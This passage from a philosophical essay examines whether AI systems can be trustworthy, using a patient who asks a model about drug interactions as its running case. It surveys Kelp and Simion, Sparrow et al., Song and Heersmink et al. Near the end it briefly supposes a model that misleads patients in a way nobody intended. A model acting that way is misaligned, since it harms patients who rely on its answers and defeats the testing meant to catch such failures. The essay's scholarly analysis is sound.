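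### Carter and Nyrup on bad functions

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, turns this kind of worry into a dilemma. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, sometimes by recommending conspiracy theories. If every function creates obligations that matter for trustworthiness, a system that does this perfectly is perfectly trustworthy, which seems absurd. If only functions of representing the world accurately count, the cancer program still qualifies, but most AI systems do not. AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, would be no more trustworthy than the recommendation system. At the time, Carter put ChatGPT in the same group because its makers had optimized it for fluent conversation and put fluency ahead of accuracy when the two conflicted. Developers have since rewarded accuracy more directly, at least where they can check it, so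 the classification may no longer hold.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept the first option and deny that it is absurd. In their view, the recommendation system is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be counted on to kill when the boss orders it. Moral norms determine whether we should use such a system or change it, but they do not affect how trustworthy it is.

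This is consistent, and it gives the patient a useful rule, which is to always ask what a system is trustworthy at. The assistant on the store's website may be trustworthy at selling but not at advising. But people who ask whether they can trust an adviser usually want to know whether it will serve their interests. A gang member's victims shouldn't trust him just because he is trustworthy to his boss.

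Rune Nyrup, who shares the worry about recommendation systems, proposes deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. This would suit the patient, because a model that gives advice about medicines has taken on part of a pharmacist's role, and so might inherit the duty to ask what else the patient is taking, whatever its makers intended. Kelp and Simion reply that the practice of recommending videos could fulfill its social function perfectly and still spread conspiracy theories. They add that if Nyrup says moral norms govern such practices, then factory robots would have moral duties too, since they have also taken over human roles. This reply seems weaker against a model that gives advice, because a factory robot does not address anyone, and much of what we expect from a pharmacist comes from her addressing us.

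### Can a function be owed to anyone?

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that trustworthiness requires good will. One of her objections, as Kelp and Simion report it, is that their account allows AI systems to betray us. They answer that this may not be so strange. In an example of Hawley's, John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably expect sandwiches in the sense of predicting them, but not in the sense of holding him to it, so they would have no right to feel betrayed if he stopped. The second kind of expectation, which depends on a norm, separates trust from reliance. AI systems are subject to norms that come from their functions, so we can have this kind of expectation about them.

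They add that ordinary speech supports their view, since people say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbor's old wreck. They also argue that if trust required a risk of betrayal, nobody could trust a perfectly good and all-powerful God, yet the official motto of the United States is "In God we trust".

Choi's case in *The Trustworthiness of AI* poses a problem for the argument about expectations, although Choi uses it for a different purpose. Perhaps rich people ought to give money to the poor even if no poor person has a right to it. A rich man who gives nothing then fails an obligation, but it would be odd for any particular poor person to feel betrayed, because he did not owe her the money. If so, betrayal requires an obligation to someone, not just a norm. A heart that stops beating has failed to do what it ought to, but it owed its owner nothing. Likewise, the model's function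 may determine how it ought to answer, but not whether it owes the patient a true answer.

Choi also questions whether functions create obligations at all. Suppose a bioengineer makes a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles, and she has survived only because she is good at it. She has both kinds of function, but she is surely not obliged to spend her life navigating. Kelp and Simion answer that a thing need not perform its function in all circumstances. A navigation device that nobody ever installs in a car violates no obligation, because it only has to guide people when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarifies their view but does not really answer the objection, because the engineered woman could be in a car, in perfect health and holding a map, and still have no obligation to navigate.

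Choi also objects that trustworthiness seems to include a willingness to do more than one has to. Ellen might phone a customer the next day to see how she is, and we may well trust her more than a pharmacist who never would. Kelp and Simion reply that many philosophers think such acts are obligatory in some sense, in which case their account already covers them. They doubt that acts that really are optional affect trustworthiness. A nursery that gives children a sticker every Friday is nicer than one that doesn't, but parents have no more reason to trust it. The sticker is a fair example, but Ellen's phone call seems a better one for Choi, because it is evidence of what she would do in an emergency.

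There is also a practical argument for calling machines trustworthy. Kelp and Simion note that AI systems already diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and that people may refuse to rely on them if they do not trust them. That would be a real loss, but a doctor could address it by showing patients the system's test results. Patients convinced by those results would be relying on the system for good reasons, and would not need to think that it owed them anything.

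### Vouching for a machine

If people do owe the patient something, perhaps we have been considering the wrong object of trust. Sparrow et al. argue that a machine cannot assert anything, so a person has to stand behind its output. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of grabbing his favorite toy and running, does not really mean it, because he doesn't grasp what the claim commits him to.

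Brandom also describes a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not claimed anything and nobody could blame it for being wrong. Sparrow et al. think that AI systems are in the parrot's position, because nothing can be responsible for its claims unless it can be responsible for its actions in general. In their view, a responsible agent must be capable of remorse and open to punishment, and we could not tell real remorse from fake remorse in something without an expressive face and body. They admit that this last step is controversial, but say their argument needs only the common view that machines are not moral agents.

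There is then a "testimony gap" when a machine produces a statement that nobody has asserted, just as philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. We rarely notice the testimony gap because somebody has usually vouched for the machine before we use it. A patient who reads a hospital thermometer is relying on the people who made, tested and bought it. Sparrow et al. hold that if nobody has vouched for a machine, its output is worthless as evidence.

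This last claim is too strong by their own standards, since they accept that we can learn from the parrot where something red is. They can still say that somebody has to take responsibility for the inference. That person might be the listener. Mr. Truetemp's neighbor, who compared his remarks with a thermometer for a month, needs nobody else to vouch for him. The patient cannot test a language model this way, because she would already need to know a good deal about drugs.

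Could the developer or the store do it for her? Vouching can mean several things:

- The company might vouch for a success rate, by stating that 97 percent of the model's answers about common drugs are true.
- It might adopt each answer as its own assertion, as a newspaper does with an unsigned editorial.
- It might accept liability, by agreeing to compensate anyone whom a false answer harms.

Careful testing can support the first. The second is much harder, because a company that adopted 10,000 answers at that rate would make about 300 false assertions, most of them to people it had never heard of. The third is possible without either of the others, and it would give the company a strong incentive to improve. But it would not by itself give the patient a reason to believe her answer, since a company might find it cheaper to pay claims than to fix the model.

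It may also be unclear who is qualified to vouch. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that machine learning leaves an "epistemic responsibility gap". Experts who understand how a thermometer works can assure the rest of us that it is working correctly, but no expert understands a large model well enough to do this for everything it produces. Sparrow et al., however, allow that someone with a record of sound judgment could vouch for a machine after observing that it was reliable over time, even if nobody could fully explain its workings. That seems right, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But such a person can vouch only for the kinds of question and the version of the model that she has observed.

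Whoever vouches for a machine's answer also cannot pass responsibility for it back to the machine. If someone disputes the answer, blaming the machine is at best an excuse. Sparrow et al. conclude that people can cover the testimony gap but never close it, because a community may always discover that it was irresponsible to accept some machine's output. They also warn against holding people responsible for statements they could not check. If a store required a pharmacist to sign off on 400 of the model's answers an hour, the patient would have someone to blame but no protection.

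If the company vouches properly, the patient has someone to trust. Song proposes that the object of trust is a network that includes designers, companies and legal institutions as well as the technology. The network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people involved have good will. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that trustworthiness belongs to a network in which people play a fundamental role. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. They also find betrayal by a network no more plausible than betrayal by an AI system.

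The first objection is a good one, but we can answer the second by specifying who betrays the patient. Suppose the store publishes honest test results and then quietly instructs its assistant to play down the dangers of its own painkiller. When the patient finds out, she can reasonably feel betrayed by the people at the store who gave the instruction. She trusted them to test the assistant fairly, to publish its failures along with its successes, and to tell her when something changed. They used the assistant to mislead her, as a dishonest grocer uses a scale.

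This division of labor works as long as the model's behavior reflects the company's choices. It works less well if the model starts misleading patients in a way that nobody intended and no reasonable test would have caught. The store has not betrayed the patient in that case, so she has been betrayed only if the model itself can wrong her.

### How users come to trust a chatbot

People do not usually work through any of this before they believe a chatbot. Heersmink and colleagues, writing about the chatbots of 2023, describe how using one can produce trust that its record doesn't justify. ChatGPT's replies appeared a word at a time, as though someone were typing, and were written in the first person. A short pause before a reply could feel like thinking. Following the philosopher Don Ihde, Heersmink and colleagues say that people can come to experience such a device as a "quasi-other", more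 than an object but less than an animal or a person.

Ease of use also makes people less likely to question a chatbot. Someone used to one stops noticing the program and thinks only about the subject, as an experienced carpenter stops noticing the hammer and attends only to the nail. The replies are easy to understand and one question leads to another, so there is never an obvious moment to ask whether the source is any good. Usually only a plain mistake makes the user notice the program again. In March 2023 ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will start to doubt the other answers too, but someone who doesn't will carry on as before.

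A listener who followed some philosophers' accounts of testimony would be more likely to accept a chatbot's false answers. Tyler Burge holds that we may normally accept what someone presents as true if we can understand it, because intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend to say what is true. Heersmink and colleagues point out that a chatbot's false answers are just as intelligible as its true ones. A listener who demands positive reasons to believe a speaker is only slightly safer, since she may count the reply's confidence and polish among those reasons.

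Their account rests mainly on reflection about what using these systems is like and on some earlier research suggesting that people trust chatbots more when they seem more human. It does not measure how many users trust these systems too much. Some of its examples are also out of date, since many models now search and cite sources, one of the account's proposed remedies.

By "trust", Heersmink and colleagues mostly mean expecting a thing to be competent at its task, which Baier would probably call reliance. The distinction matters because the experience they describe can lead to two errors. A user may think the chatbot is more accurate than it is, or she may think it cares about her. Someone who has discussed her illness with a model every night for a month may feel that it wants her to get well. If the model is very accurate, she is right to rely on it but may still be wrong about its feelings.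 Another user may insist that the model is only a machine and still believe all its answers about his taxes. Publishing success rates would help him, but the woman who is ill would need something else, perhaps a design that did not encourage her to see the model as a friend. Heersmink and colleagues concede, however, that constant reminders of what it is would make a chatbot less pleasant to use.

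### What the patient needs

Suppose the patient asks the same question about a new pair of drugs, and the model replies that they are safe together. The accounts differ on what conditions must hold before she could trust that answer, or at least accept it.

| Account | What has to be in place | Where she might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Someone whose good will toward her she can count on | Ellen, or people at the company |
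| Assurance view | A competent speaker who takes responsibility for this answer | Ellen, or a company that adopts the answer as its own |
| Zagzebski | A conscientious judgment of her own that the source is likelier to be right than she is | Test results from people she has reason to trust |
| Simion and Kelp | A strong disposition to do what its function requires, where the function includes true answers about drugs | The model itself |
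| Sparrow et al. | A suitably placed person who vouches for the output | The developer, the store, a regulator or a pharmacist |

If she only has to decide whether to take a pill tonight, the speaker's good test results on questions like hers are the most useful thing she can have, because even a well-meaning speaker could give her a wrong answer that kills her. But she still has to trust someone to produce those results, keep them up to date and resist the temptation to hide the bad ones.

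The accounts differ more sharply if the answer is false and she ends up in the hospital. One error does not show that the model lacked a strong disposition to answer truly, so for Simion and Kelp it may still have been trustworthy. On the assurance view, she has a complaint only if someone vouched for the answer. If the company had warned her that the model might be wrong on one question in thirty, she may have no grounds to reproach anyone.

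The patient could ask Ellen to look at the answer before acting on it. If Ellen checks it and repeats it, the patient has the word of someone who knows about drugs and will have to answer for what she said. If Ellen is busy and just reads the screen aloud, the patient has someone to blame but no better reason to think the drugs are safe.
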